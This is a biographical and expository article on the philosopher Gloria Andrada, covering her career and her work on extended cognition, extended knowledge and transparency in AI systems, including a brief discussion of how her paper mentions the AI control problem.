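# Gloria Andrada: career and work on extended cognition, knowledge and AI

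## Education, posts in Lisbon and the move to Madrid

Gloria Andrada is a philosopher of mind, cognitive science and knowledge. She works in Madrid at the Institute of Philosophy of CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council, on a Ramón y Cajal contract, a fixed-term research contract that the Spanish state awards by competition. Before that she worked twice at the NOVA Institute of Philosophy (IFILNOVA) in Lisbon. Her profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, says she is interested in cognitive abilities and skills and in how cultural environments affect human thinking. Much of her research concerns extended cognition, the view that a person's thinking can be partly made up of things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone. She has asked whether people can know things through such devices, what it means to call an AI system transparent, and whether a skill that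 depends on technology still belongs to the person who uses it.

### The extended mind

The idea goes back to "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. According to a footnote, which Sergio Quintero Martín keeps in his Spanish translation, *La mente extendida* (2023), their names appear in order of their degree of belief in the central thesis, with Clark first.

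Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes all new information in a notebook, which he carries with him and consults whenever he needs to act. Otto and Inga, who has an ordinary memory, both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls the address, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it, because the information was available in her memory. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

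Andrada explains the reasoning behind the example in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito. The reasoning starts from what Clark and Chalmers called the parity principle. Under this principle, if something outside the body helps a person carry out a task, and people would readily call its contribution cognitive if it happened inside the head, then that contribution is cognitive. The principle rests on a common-sense form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a memory or a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of, which means that paper can hold one just as brain tissue can.

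Parity removes one reason for leaving the notebook out, namely its location. It does not settle which objects qualify, and with no further test a mind might spread to every library and website its owner had ever used. Clark and Chalmers therefore stressed that the object should be portable, generally available and constant from one setting to the next. Philosophers now know the resulting test as the "glue and trust" conditions:

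- The object is available when the person needs it.
- The person can get at its contents easily.
- The person accepts what it delivers more or less automatically, much as people accept what they remember.

Otto's notebook meets all the criteria. An encyclopaedia kept at home fails the availability criterion when its owner is out, and a website fails the automatic acceptance criterion if the reader double-checks its contents.

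Andrada's first research problem, which she took up in her doctoral thesis, came from the condition of automatic acceptance. Checking one's sources seems to be a large part of being a careful knower, but under this condition, a habit of checking the notebook seems to count against its being part of Otto's thinking.

Many philosophers who accept extended cognition dislike the emphasis on parity. John Sutton and Richard Menary, among others, objected that it makes inner and outer resources look more alike than they are. Written records usually last longer than memory traces in the brain, pass more easily from one person or medium to another, and can be rearranged in more ways. On this approach, which Sutton called the second wave, people use notebooks because of those differences, since brain, body and tool each contribute something the others lack. Whether a tool is part of the cognitive system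 or merely supports it then depends on how closely the person has integrated it into their routines, which is a matter of degree. Training also matters a great deal, because people learn to read, write and use a smartphone through enculturation, the shaping of their abilities by the practices and tools of their culture.

The second wave is more realistic, but it gives up the clear verdict that a checklist of conditions provides on cases like Otto's notebook. On a scale of integration, there are many middle cases where it is hard to say whether a phone is part of someone's thinking or a handy tool. Andrada works in this second-wave tradition. In the chapter, she assumes that extended cognition is possible and that many actual cases exist, and asks what follows for knowledge. She therefore does not answer the objection that Otto just uses his notebook, as a carpenter uses a hammer.

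### Studies in Madrid and Barcelona

Andrada studied philosophy as an undergraduate at the Autonomous University of Madrid (UAM). She then completed a master's in Cognitive Science and Language at the University of Barcelona, according to her IFILNOVA page, *Gloria Andrada*. She returned to UAM for her doctorate and was a researcher in training there from 2015 to 2019 under FPI, a Spanish grant scheme for doctoral students.

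In those years Andrada visited the University of Edinburgh (2016), Macquarie University in Sydney (2017) and the University of Glasgow (2018), according to her CV on Ciência Vitae, Portugal's national CV platform for researchers. Edinburgh's philosophy department had hosted the Extended Knowledge project, a three-year programme funded by the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, on how far philosophers should rethink knowledge, learning and justification if cognition can reach beyond brain and body. It is unclear whether Andrada had any part in the project, since her CV gives only the university and the year. J. Adam Carter, of Glasgow's COGITO Epistemology Research Centre, later co-wrote *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension* (2024) with her.

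Her supervisor at UAM was Jesús Vega Encabo, professor of logic and philosophy of science, who works on artefacts and on how people depend on others and on instruments for knowledge. He was interested in her topic himself and gave a talk called "For and against extended knowledge" in Paris in October 2017. From 2018 to 2020 he led a state-funded project on intellectual autonomy among people who depend on others for knowledge, and Andrada acknowledges that grant in her 2021 chapter. Vega Encabo's *Currículum abreviado (CVA)* (2025) lists her thesis as *Extended Knowers: A Philosophical Exploration of the Extended Knowledge Dilemma*. She defended it on 29 June 2020 and passed cum laude. Andrada's CV also lists an international mention and UAM's extraordinary doctoral award for 2020.

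### Lisbon, Los Angeles and Lisbon again

Andrada started work in Lisbon before she defended her doctorate, as a research assistant at IFILNOVA from 2019 to 2020. Her Madrid and Lisbon circles already knew each other. In November 2019 a UAM group called AEGEA met with the Lisbon Mind and Reasoning Group for two days on "Self and Knowledge on the Internet", where Vega Encabo gave a talk on knowing and understanding through the internet. Because her doctorate and job overlapped, the note on contributors in the 2021 volume lists her as both a research fellow in Lisbon and a PhD candidate in Madrid, which was true when she wrote the chapter but out of date when the book appeared.

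In 2021 she won two Spanish postdoctoral fellowships, the Juan de la Cierva Formación and the Margarita Salas, and Glasgow offered her a teaching post. From 2021 to 2022 she was a lecturer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she taught philosophy of mind, theory of knowledge, and feminist metaphysics and epistemology. She also draws on feminist epistemology in the 2021 chapter, using its long-standing argument that knowers differ in their bodies and social positions to criticise theories of extended cognition that treat all users of a device as alike.

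She returned to IFILNOVA in July 2022 as a junior researcher, with funding from FCT, the Portuguese science foundation, for a project on cognitive abilities and injustice. From August to December that year she was also a visiting scholar at the University of California, Irvine. By her own count, by 2024 she had 16 publications, 95 citations on Google Scholar and 48 talks, 29 of them by invitation, in places including Bochum, Vienna, Boulder and Cuernavaca.

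### Colleagues in Lisbon

Andrada did most of her work at the institute in two groups, ArgLab and the Lisbon Mind and Reasoning Group. From July 2022 she organised ArgLab's monthly research colloquium with Giulia Terzian and Maria Grazia Rossi. The Lisbon Mind and Reasoning Group has been closer to her own subject. Klaus Gärtner's Ciência Vitae entry lists him as a founding member from September 2013. The group's members have worked on consciousness, the self, predictive theories of the brain and technology. In July 2018 they held a workshop on enculturation with Menary as the featured speaker.

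Robert Clowes, the group's coordinator, has been Andrada's most regular collaborator in Lisbon. His entry on Ciência Vitae lists a first degree in English and philosophy from Keele University, a master's in applied informatics from Middlesex University, with a dissertation on artificial intelligence and music, and a doctorate from the cognitive science programme at the University of Sussex in 2008. He has since written about electronic memory, cloud computing and reading on screens, focusing on how such technologies affect the people who rely on them. Paul Smart, of the University of Southampton in England, approaches similar questions through the study of the Web. He wrote *Minds Online* (2017), a long survey of the overlap between Web science, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, with Clowes and the philosopher Richard Heersmink.

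Andrada, Clowes and Smart wrote two papers, one on transparency in AI systems and the other on whether users have to stop paying attention to a device for it to count as part of their minds. Andrada and Clowes also wrote "Situating Mental Depth" (2022).

The group was already interested in technology before she arrived. In June 2016 it held a workshop in Lisbon centred on the philosopher Susan Schneider, called "Minds, Selves and 21st Century Technology", and the volume by Clowes and colleagues grew out of it. The editors propose that a "mind-technology problem" has succeeded the old mind-body problem. They argue that Descartes's successors puzzled over how an immaterial mind could move a body, while philosophers now face a cluster of questions about what minds are, raised by living with machines that behave intelligently. Andrada's chapter is in the part of the book on the extended mind.

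During her second spell in Lisbon she helped to organise a run of events on these themes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Workshop on human agency and the self, with the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh |
| June 2023 | Lisbon workshop on feminist philosophy of mind |
| November 2023 | International conference "Cognitive Ecologies, Values, and Disruptive Technologies" |

Vega Encabo came from Madrid to speak at the November conference, three years after he had supervised her thesis.

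NOVA is separate from the University of Lisbon, where Gärtner works in the Centre for Philosophy of Sciences. That centre and IFILNOVA jointly held a symposium on the mind-technology problem in October 2021. Andrada lists no post at the University of Lisbon, so her ties to it seem to be through colleagues such as Gärtner.

Her CV also lists one activity outside academia, a consultation meeting with Spain's Ministry of Digital Transformation on 13 February 2024. The CV does not give the meeting's subject, so her publications are a better source for her views on AI policy.

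### The return to Madrid

Several public pages still place Andrada in Lisbon, including her IFILNOVA page and an earlier PhilPeople profile in which she calls herself an FCT junior researcher. On her CV, the Lisbon contract runs from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2028.

In her current PhilPeople profile, Andrada dates the Lisbon post from 2022 to 2025 and gives CSIC as her employer. A 2025 programme from her new institute, CSIC's Instituto de Filosofía, titled *Investigaciones y Proyectos Ramón y Cajal*, lists her as presenting her project there on 6 October 2025, alongside six other researchers. The 2028 date was therefore probably the planned end of a six-year contract that she left about halfway through. Her new project is titled *Tecnologías de la mente* ("Technologies of the mind") and deals with enculturation, cognitive development and human flourishing.

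## Can a device give its user knowledge? The papers of 2019 to 2021

If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, he seems to know the museum's address before he looks it up, just as Inga does. Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, found a difficulty with this inference. The care Otto would need to take with his notebook to count as knowing the address also seems to make the notebook a mere tool, not part of his memory. Philosophers call this the extended knowledge dilemma, and Andrada's early papers largely try to resolve it.

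### The extended knowledge dilemma

The difficulty comes from virtue epistemology, a family of theories that count a true belief as knowledge only if the believer reached it through some ability of their own. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard illustrates this with an imagined character, Temp, who forms beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is faulty, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, yet he does not know the temperature, because his beliefs are true thanks to the helper rather than his own ability.

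Pritchard thought Otto had a better claim to knowledge than Temp. In his version of the story, Otto notices that his memory is failing and takes up the notebook to compensate, so he deserves credit for his true beliefs. Clark objected that he and Chalmers had left that detail out on purpose. People rarely check whether their own memory is reliable before using it, and the more Otto treats the notebook as a source he has to check, the less it resembles memory.

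The dilemma rests on two premises:

- To know something, a person must be aware, at least to some extent, of where the knowledge comes from.
- A device can be part of a person's thinking only if the person is mostly unaware of it.

If Otto looks up the address and wonders whether he copied it correctly, he meets the requirement for knowledge, but he is treating the notebook as he would a guidebook. If he reads the address and sets off without a thought, the notebook is working like memory, but Otto looks more like Temp, since no care on his part explains why he is right. So he can have knowledge or extended cognition, but not both. Clark saw this as a threat to the extended mind itself, since it would be odd if a notebook could hold Otto's beliefs but never his knowledge.

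Clark's solution was to keep the premise about extension and weaken the one about knowledge. He draws on theories of the brain as a prediction machine that constantly estimates how reliable each source of information is and gives the better ones more weight. This can happen without the person noticing. Clark imagines a second Temp whose helper takes Wednesdays off. Her brain picks up the pattern, and on Wednesdays she ignores the thermometer without realising that she distrusts it. Otto's brain could monitor his notebook in the same way, and he would then be careful enough to have knowledge without being aware of the notebook. In *New humans?*, a 2018 chapter that restates the dilemma, Carter, Clark and Palermos were also optimistic that people can gain knowledge through technology closely coupled to them.

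### Can Otto check his notebook?

In "Mind the notebook", published online in *Synthese* in 2019, Andrada instead rejected the premise about extension. On her view, Otto's notebook can be part of his thinking however carefully he examines it.

Her argument uses the same functionalism that Clark and Chalmers relied on, which counts something as memory if it stores information and retrieves it to guide action. People can do this deliberately. Someone who repeats a phone number aloud to hold on to it is still using their memory. Andrada imagines a Careful Inga and a Careful Otto, who take trouble over what they recall or look up. They still store information, retrieve it and act on it, as their less careful counterparts do. Otto's care should not disqualify his notebook as memory any more than Inga's care disqualifies her recall.

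Andrada defends only the claim that knowledge can result from an extended process, such as Otto looking things up in his notebook. She takes no position here on whether his beliefs themselves are partly in the notebook.

This argument works well against Clark because it uses his own test, but it is less useful for showing where memory ends and consultation begins. A tourist with a guidebook also retrieves information and acts on it, so if care makes no difference, something else must distinguish the tourist from Otto. The obvious candidates are constant availability, easy access and long practice, and Otto has more of all three with his notebook than the tourist has with the guidebook. There is therefore still a difference between a part of the mind and a tool, but only one of degree, which second-wave theorists already accept.

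Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, tested the conditions for extension on a smartphone with GPS. According to a 2018 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their main case is a driver who navigates by phone. They argue that users of technology often have a duty to check it, especially when the stakes are high, so the phone fails the condition of automatic acceptance. They would drop that condition and reconsider the extended mind altogether. Andrada also drops the condition, but she keeps the extended mind.

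That creates a problem, because automatic acceptance helped to limit how far a mind could spread. *Digitally extended knowledge* (*Synthese*, 2024) returns to the worry that knowledge, which philosophers widely regard as an achievement, might spread too far and too easily.

Careful Otto also needs something to check his notebook against. In the volume that NDPR reviewed, Carter and Jesper Kallestrup pointed out that he cannot establish the notebook's reliability by looking in it, or by relying on his biological memory, which is unreliable in the example. NDPR's reviewer replied that circularity troubles most theories of knowledge, so theories of extended knowledge may be no worse off. That seems right about the theories, but Otto still has a practical problem that Inga does not, because she can compare one memory with others she has reason to trust.

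There may also be a less radical way out of the dilemma. Andrada notes that it would be a fallacy if the awareness that knowledge requires were different from the awareness that rules out extension. She thinks a single account of both is needed, but the two could matter at different times. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, suggest that people examine an online system while becoming familiar with it, learn when to trust it, and can then accept its answers automatically. Clark similarly allows that a real Otto would probably begin by thinking hard about his notebook, but adds that he must move beyond that stage.

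This fits many familiar devices, but less well when a device changes after its user has stopped checking it. Smart and Clowes themselves raise this problem about Google Search, saying that users may have to keep verifying its results if its reliability varies from year to year. Andrada's account fits such cases better because it allows users to keep checking.

### What using an extension feels like

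If automatic trust does not distinguish a part of the mind from a tool, perhaps the user's experience does. Many philosophers think that skilled users stop noticing a tool and attend to the task instead, which is called transparency-in-use. The usual example is a blind person who, after enough practice, feels the ground at the tip of their cane and no longer notices the handle in their palm. Clark contrasts Otto's easy use of his notebook with struggling to use new software, when the program itself becomes the problem.

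In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* (2020), Andrada questions the assumption that skilled people act without thinking. In an influential account, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued that people monitor their actions while they are learning or when circumstances are unusual, and otherwise respond automatically. Andrada counters with the philosopher Barbara Montero's description of a classical guitarist who thinks about his movements throughout a performance. She also separates attention from effort. Brian Bruya and Yi-Yuan Tang argue that meditation, crafts and video games can demand a lot of attention without feeling like hard work. Otto can hardly avoid paying attention when he reads his notes and works out what they mean, but this need not feel like a struggle. Andrada accepts, however, that he should not have to consciously decide to use the notebook every time.

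The guitarist is good evidence that a person can act skillfully while paying attention to what he is doing. But he is attending to his playing, not doubting his guitar, and Clark worried about a user who asks whether the device is reliable. Andrada's evidence about skill therefore supports the claim that awareness is harmless better than it supports the claim that scrutiny is harmless.

How much Clark needed transparency-in-use is also debatable. In 2008 he wrote that experience was "no more than a clue" to whether a device is part of the mind. Andrada replies that by 2015 he was treating conscious encounters with a device as preventing extension, which is a much stronger claim.

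Philosophers expect tools to drop out of attention because they think people's own bodies do. Andrada's other argument starts from her doubt that this is true of everyone. Iris Marion Young, in her essay "Throwing Like a Girl", described how some women in Western industrial societies experience their bodies as burdens, partly because of how others look at them and what others expect. If a woman's own body does not drop out of her attention, it is strange to require that her notebook do so. Andrada objects to theorists treating one way of living in a body as the standard for everybody, but she does not conclude that such women cannot have extended minds.

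Even if all bodies were transparent to their owners, she adds, devices might feel different and still be part of the mind. She draws on Kathy Howery's work with teenagers who use speech-generating devices. People who use these devices communicate 15 to 25 times more slowly than people who speak unaided, and conversations tend to move on without them. Howery suggests that they may need more time from other people, not only faster technology. Anyone who judged their experience by how closely it resembled ordinary speech would miss this. Andrada thinks philosophers make a similar mistake when they expect Otto's use of his notebook to feel like Inga's remembering.

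A defender of transparency could accept all of this and say that when the experience is very different, the device is probably not part of the mind. Andrada replies that this takes the wrong case as a model. A chip connected directly to the brain might well feel like ordinary memory, but Otto extends his memory by handling, reading and writing in a notebook, and that should feel like something. He may also have to work harder than Inga, but that does not make the notebook a mere aid. This reply shows that one need not accept the defender's test, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the notebook was part of Otto's mind to begin with.

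Andrada still thinks extensions have a characteristic feel. To describe it, she draws on Frédérique de Vignemont's work on why people experience their bodies as their own. De Vignemont argues that this feeling of ownership goes beyond familiarity and includes an urge to protect the body, because survival depends on it. Otto might have a similar but weaker feeling about his notebook, since losing it would be disastrous for him. Andrada also expects using the notebook to feel fluent, and expects the good feelings to fade if it starts to become unreliable.

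Andrada anticipates the objection that she is now modelling devices on bodies, which she had criticised. She replies that the comparison is only a starting point, since people have no inner sense of a notebook's position as they do of their limbs'. A more serious problem is that people feel protective of many things they never think with, such as a wedding ring. The feeling seems to depend on how much an object matters to someone, whether or not they think with it. Andrada herself later became more sceptical. Her 2022 paper with Smart and Clowes challenges the idea that facts about experience can settle such disputes, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

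### Culture and material tools

Young's essay is partly about upbringing, since girls learn how to hold and move their bodies. Andrada had already written about how culture shapes thinking in *Cognition as an Extended and Enculturated Skill*, a short commentary on Sally Haslanger for the *Australasian Philosophical Review* in 2019. Haslanger, an American philosopher best known for her work on gender and race, had argued that cognition is a skill shaped by culture, and Andrada sets out to complement that view.

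Andrada first adds an account of enculturation that draws more on empirical work, and then adds physical objects. Culture includes notebooks and instruments as well as symbols, and if cognition can extend, some of these objects are part of the thinking process. She argues that both additions would serve the aims of Haslanger's project and encourage a more critical philosophy of cognitive science.

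Haslanger could accept one of the two additions, the account of learning, and remain neutral about the other, extended cognition. A person who learns at school to do sums in their head has an enculturated ability with no parts outside the body, and as Andrada acknowledges in *Epistemic complementarity* (2021), many human abilities may be like this. Haslanger could also agree that tools shape how people think without agreeing that the tools are parts of anyone's mind.

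### Knower, device and environment

In the 2021 chapter, Andrada brings bodies, tools and culture together in a theory of extended knowledge. She argues that most philosophers in the field had taken the parity principle from the debate about the mind and applied it to knowledge. Carter's 2013 version says that if people would readily credit someone with knowledge when a process took place entirely in the head, they should do the same when part of it takes place outside.

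The principle guards against prejudice in favour of the brain, but it also encourages philosophers to assume that devices need no more care than eyes and ears. Evolution has tuned the senses, and they mostly work without supervision, whereas a notebook is only as reliable as what its owner writes in it. Andrada argues that if tools differ from brains, as second-wave theorists stress, they may also need a different kind of care.

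She calls this care epistemic hygiene, a term from Clark. At a minimum, a person's way of forming beliefs must be reliable, and something must respond when its reliability changes. People can meet these requirements actively, by inspecting a source, or passively, through processes they do not notice. Too much epistemic hygiene can be harmful, as with ordinary hygiene. Clark thought only the passive kind was compatible with extended cognition. Andrada thinks the amount a person has to do depends on the person, the device and the surroundings.

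She begins with the person, applying the feminist argument that knowers differ. A philosopher with a good memory may assume that remembering is effortless for everyone and base the requirements for knowledge on that assumption.

The device matters because it can break down, or work perfectly while holding false information. It also matters how easily someone could alter that information. Andrada therefore thinks that teaching internet users to be honest, diligent and thorough, as Heersmink and Sutton propose, is not enough. Smart and Clowes similarly object to making individual citizens responsible for the reliability of what they find online, when governments and rich technology companies could do more. They point out that Wikipedia already has automated defences against malicious edits.

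Andrada's account of the surroundings draws on Sanford Goldberg's work on how people depend on one another for knowledge. Someone who buys a device from a recognised manufacturer is entitled to expect that its designers followed the relevant standards, and so has less to check. If standards are poor or training is missing, the user has more to check.

Andrada tests the framework on an updated Otto, who has mild dementia and wears a smartwatch. He records voice notes on it, updates his reminders in the afternoon, and once a fortnight uses them to meet Inga and go to the museum. The watch is harder to forget than a notebook, but dementia can make it difficult to plan and to monitor one's own behaviour, and Otto might not notice if someone tampered with his reminders. Studies of real patients suggest that such watches help only after careful training. Andrada therefore adds a carer, Greg, who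 goes through the reminders with Otto every afternoon, and she suggests that apps could alert him when something goes wrong. Greg also helps with the circularity problem, because Otto can now check with someone other than himself and his device.

Andrada, citing work by Zoe Drayson and Clark, raises the objection that this Otto depends so heavily on Greg and the watch that he has lost control of the process, and that it is no longer his own extended cognition or his own knowledge. She replies that thinking and knowing often depend on other people and on things, and that a theory of extended knowledge has to work out how this dependence is distributed, even where the individual is not mainly in control. That is a reasonable research programme, but it does not yet answer the objection.

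Pritchard's work suggests half an answer. He describes Jenny, who arrives in an unfamiliar town, asks a sensible-looking stranger for directions and so comes to know the way. The stranger supplied the information, but Jenny would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed an absurd reply, and Pritchard thinks this is enough ability for her to have knowledge. Otto could know his plans through Greg in the same way. However, nobody thinks the stranger is part of Jenny's mind. If Otto's case is like hers, he has knowledge without extended cognition, one of the two options Clark's dilemma left him.

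## Two kinds of transparency in AI systems, 2021 to 2023

Otto's notebook is simple enough that he knows how it works, but people usually don't know how the AI systems they use work. They may find an app effortless to use and have no idea why it shows them what it does. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart ask what it would take to make such systems transparent, and why people should want that. The paper appeared online in *AI and Society* in January 2022 and in print in 2023.

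### A demand without a definition

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven key requirements, including transparency. The group wanted developers to make their systems traceable and to explain decisions in a way that suits the person asking. It also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and what that system can and cannot do. Andrada and colleagues object that the group never defined transparency, which makes its demands hard to apply. The objection is a little harsh, since a developer could act on these demands as they stand, but they give no guidance on other cases.

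Computer scientists often use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a process that users do not notice. Philosophers mean much the same by transparency-in-use, which Andrada had discussed in her 2020 paper. A designer who makes an app transparent in this sense keeps users from having to notice its workings, whereas someone who asks a bank for a transparent loan algorithm wants to see how it works.

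A system can have either kind of transparency without the other. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2019) pointed out that people may understand exactly how a device functions even when it is broken and useless, and that they may be unable to understand the inner workings of a device they use without thinking about it. Andrada and colleagues thought the two debates had been almost entirely separate, and set out to connect them.

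### Seeing into a system

They use "reflective transparency" for being able to see into a system, and divide it into three types.

Information transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its algorithms or training data, so that people can judge whether it is fair, safe or lawful. Different people, such as regulators and ordinary users, may need quite different information to decide whether a system is trustworthy. Even the designers of a neural network may not know exactly how it produced a result, but Andrada and colleagues do not think this excuses them.

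Material transparency concerns what a system is made of and what it takes to build and run it, including energy, mining and labour. Andrada and her colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's 2019 report that training some AI systems can emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, and work by Amnesty International and Afrewatch on child labour in cobalt mines. A company can reveal such things only by disclosing information, so material and information transparency are less distinct than their names suggest. A separate name is still useful because a company could publish all its code and data without revealing how much electricity it used.

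Transformational transparency concerns how a system changes its users. A system lacks this transparency when its use changes people's abilities in important ways that they cannot see. GPS, for example, can alter how people find their way and how well they do it. The changes may be good or bad, but ordinary users have no access to data about them. Users may also come to depend on a system to remember things, which could affect their job prospects or their sense of who they are. Andrada and colleagues add that companies may deliberately entice people into relying on systems that change them.

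This is the most distinctive part of the taxonomy and probably the hardest to put into practice. A company can publish its algorithm, but it cannot report how the software affects customers' sense of direction unless somebody has measured the effect, by following users over time or comparing them with people who navigate unaided. Even then the result would be an average, so a particular driver would not learn how the software had affected her. The engineer who wrote the routing software could also be unaware of its effect on her own wayfinding.

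Users sometimes get a clue to their reliance on a system through what Smart, Heersmink and Clowes had earlier called a "capability echo", in which people feel the system's absence when they are without it, perhaps as a loss of ability. But this clue can come late, as when a driver's phone dies on an unfamiliar road.

Walmsley's *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2020) had already distinguished "outward" transparency, which concerns relations between an AI system, its developers, its users and the media, from "functional" transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings. Andrada and colleagues treat both as forms of reflective transparency, so in their view Walmsley's taxonomy leaves out what it is like to use a system.

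### Seeing through a system

They describe that other side using a distinction from Heersmink. A device has procedural transparency when the user can handle it fluently, and representational transparency when the user can easily interpret what it shows. The two need different skills, so someone may swipe and zoom around a digital map without thinking and still misread its symbols.

Both forms depend on practice. In several studies, people's brains represented the space around the body differently after they had used a tool for a while. Researchers have interpreted this as the brain treating the tool as part of the body.

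Designers usually want transparency-in-use, but it also raises an ethical worry. Many AI products fit so smoothly into what people are doing that they go unnoticed, while how they work stays hidden. Users' choices may then become biased in ways they cannot detect.

Andrada and colleagues insist that both kinds of transparency are relations between a technology and particular people, and that both come in degrees. A company's undisclosed carbon footprint, for example, is opaque to the public but not to the company, while the meaning of a neural network's weights may be opaque to everyone. They think the ethics of AI should deal with what actual people can see, even if a system might in principle be transparent to some mind greater than a human one.

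### What each kind does for the user

How much transparency should a system have, and of which kind? Andrada and colleagues think the answer depends on what one wants it for, and they choose human agency, the capacity to act. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they separate basic agency, which is simply being able to do things, from strong agency, which includes reflecting on one's projects and organising them over time. They warn that they are not endorsing this distinction and that the two are probably more intertwined in real life. Combining it with the two kinds of transparency gives four results:

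| | Basic agency | Strong agency |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency-in-use | People need it to act fluently through a tool. | It can provide a basis for regulating technology, but sometimes gets in the way of using it reflectively. |
| Reflective transparency | Too much of it, or the wrong sort at the wrong time, can stop people acting. | People need it to think about their dealings with a system and reshape them. |

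The main example is Google Maps. A driver needs to watch the road, and frequent interruptions with details about route changes could be dangerous. When planning a journey at home, the same person may want to know why the algorithm prefers one road to another, how well it is performing and how to change what it does. The app can offer both kinds of transparency because she needs them at different times.

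Facebook's news feed, by contrast, used a ranking algorithm, EdgeRank, that let people keep up with friends so smoothly that they hardly noticed it. But they could not see how it chose which posts to show them, and they could do little to customise it. Andrada and colleagues suggest that some industrial decision-support systems are open to inspection by their users but awkward to operate. A system that is opaque in both ways may still be useful, but people will struggle to understand or control it when it goes wrong.

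The examples show that the two kinds of transparency can coexist, at least when a user has time to stop and think. They also show that the term "reflective transparency" is ambiguous. It is defined as seeing into a system, but in the Google Maps example it includes being able to intervene and customise. A user can have one without the other. A driver can tell an app to avoid toll roads without understanding anything about its algorithm, and Facebook could explain its ranking in full while giving users no way to change it. Strong agency seems to require both understanding and the power to act on it, but disclosure provides only understanding.

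The Google Maps example also leaves out transformational transparency, although GPS was used to introduce the concept. A planning screen that explains the route does not show the driver how years of following such routes have affected her.

### How much of each?

Andrada and colleagues recommend that the AI systems people constantly interact with should offer some of both kinds of transparency, at least if the aim is to promote human agency. They think making technologies customisable in this way could be a fundamental part of fitting AI into society. Some opacity is therefore acceptable, since a system that displayed all its workings all the time would be hard to use.

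The recommendation rules out very little. A designer cannot tell from it how much explanation is enough, or which of the three types of reflective transparency to prioritize when money or screen space is short. It also leaves open who has to understand the system. Andrada and colleagues allow that either an individual or a group may gain control by understanding a system, so it might be enough for a regulator to inspect Facebook's ranking on everyone's behalf. That would protect users, but it would not help them reflect on their own habits, and that kind of reflection is how strong agency came into the argument.

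The recommendation also fits some AI systems better than others. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, separates machines that normally operate without a human user, such as self-driving cars, from those that work in close coupling with one, such as many phone apps. Transparency-in-use makes good sense for the apps, but less sense for people whose loan or parole depends on an algorithm, two cases that Andrada and colleagues mention at the start of their paper. These people do not use the system, and they lack reflective transparency and a way to challenge the decision.

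### AI control and trust

The paper is about everyday technology, but it twice mentions the control problem, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell made well known. In a footnote, Andrada and colleagues describe it as a problem of collective human agency, in which people would have to gain control over a superintelligent AI to avoid an existential threat. The footnote supports their claim that people can arguably take control of AI systems only if they can see into them to some degree and see how they might be changed. Near the end, they write that very opaque systems tend to stop users from making choices, and that this leads into "the dangerous terrain of the control problem", which they define as the problem of ensuring that AI remains compatible with human interests.

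They do not develop the point further, and everyday apps are very different from superintelligence. Facebook could control its users' feeds even though the users could not, whereas Bostrom and Russell worry about a system that nobody controls, including its makers. Seeing how the system works would presumably help in both cases, but Facebook's users mainly needed the company to give them some control over their feeds.

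They say even less about trust, which they leave to a footnote and to future work. They suggest that the amount of transparency that makes a system trustworthy may differ from the amount that supports agency, and note that the philosopher Onora O'Neill has questioned how far transparency helps people judge trustworthiness. They also observe that users do not want to keep checking equipment that works well, and infer that some transparency-in-use seems necessary for trustworthiness. That inference is doubtful, because people who never feel the need to check a system evidently trust it, but it may still not deserve their trust.

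### How a tool feels and whether it is part of the mind

*Varieties of Transparency* sets aside whether AI systems can be parts of their users' minds. The same three philosophers took up that question the same year in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* (Smart, Andrada and Clowes, 2022). They reject the view, defended by Wheeler among others, that a tool is part of someone's mind only if it is transparent while they use it.

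Smart and colleagues argue that distinguishing a part of the thinking process from something that merely influences it is a question about mechanisms, of the kind that scientists and engineers settle all the time. People can establish that a piston is part of what propels a car without asking how anything feels, so Smart and colleagues see no reason to demand a special test for minds.

A supporter of the test could reply that minds, unlike cars, have experiences. Smart and colleagues partly answer this with an argument from other species. Researchers have proposed that spiders, slime moulds and even plants have extended cognition. Nobody knows what a spider's experience is like, if it has any, so whether its web is part of its cognition has to be decided on other grounds. If those grounds are good enough for spiders, it would be odd to add a requirement about experience just for humans. This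 will not persuade anyone who denies that a spider could think with its web, but the argument requires only that it be possible.

Smart and colleagues also discuss what happens when a tool stops being transparent. Wheeler accepts that the mind then no longer extends beyond the body, and that it extends again when the tool recovers. If someone's pen breaks in the middle of a long multiplication, Smart and colleagues agree that the pen is no longer part of the calculation, but say this is because it has stopped writing. They argue that the person notices the pen because the process has broken down, and that Wheeler wrongly treats this loss of transparency as the cause.

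This is convincing for broken pens. Wheeler's other example is harder. Users of sensory substitution devices, which deliver information from one sense through another, deliberately turn their attention to a device that still works, so no breakdown explains the change in their experience. Smart and colleagues would presumably say that the device remains part of the process throughout, and Wheeler would deny it, so the example does not help to decide between them. A defender of transparency might also say that an object can be transparent in one way and opaque in another at once, as when Otto attends to his words and ignores the paper. That would help to defend the requirement, but it would also make it much easier to meet.

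Smart and colleagues argue that transparency has seemed so important because it tends to accompany skill, and skill leads people to credit one another with abilities. If a man fumbles with pen and paper, observers wonder whether he can use them at all, but if he works smoothly, they overlook the pen and say that he can do long multiplication. According to Smart and colleagues' account, which they call the dispositional hypothesis, cognition is extended when a person has an ability or a belief and the mechanism at work when they exercise it includes things outside the body.

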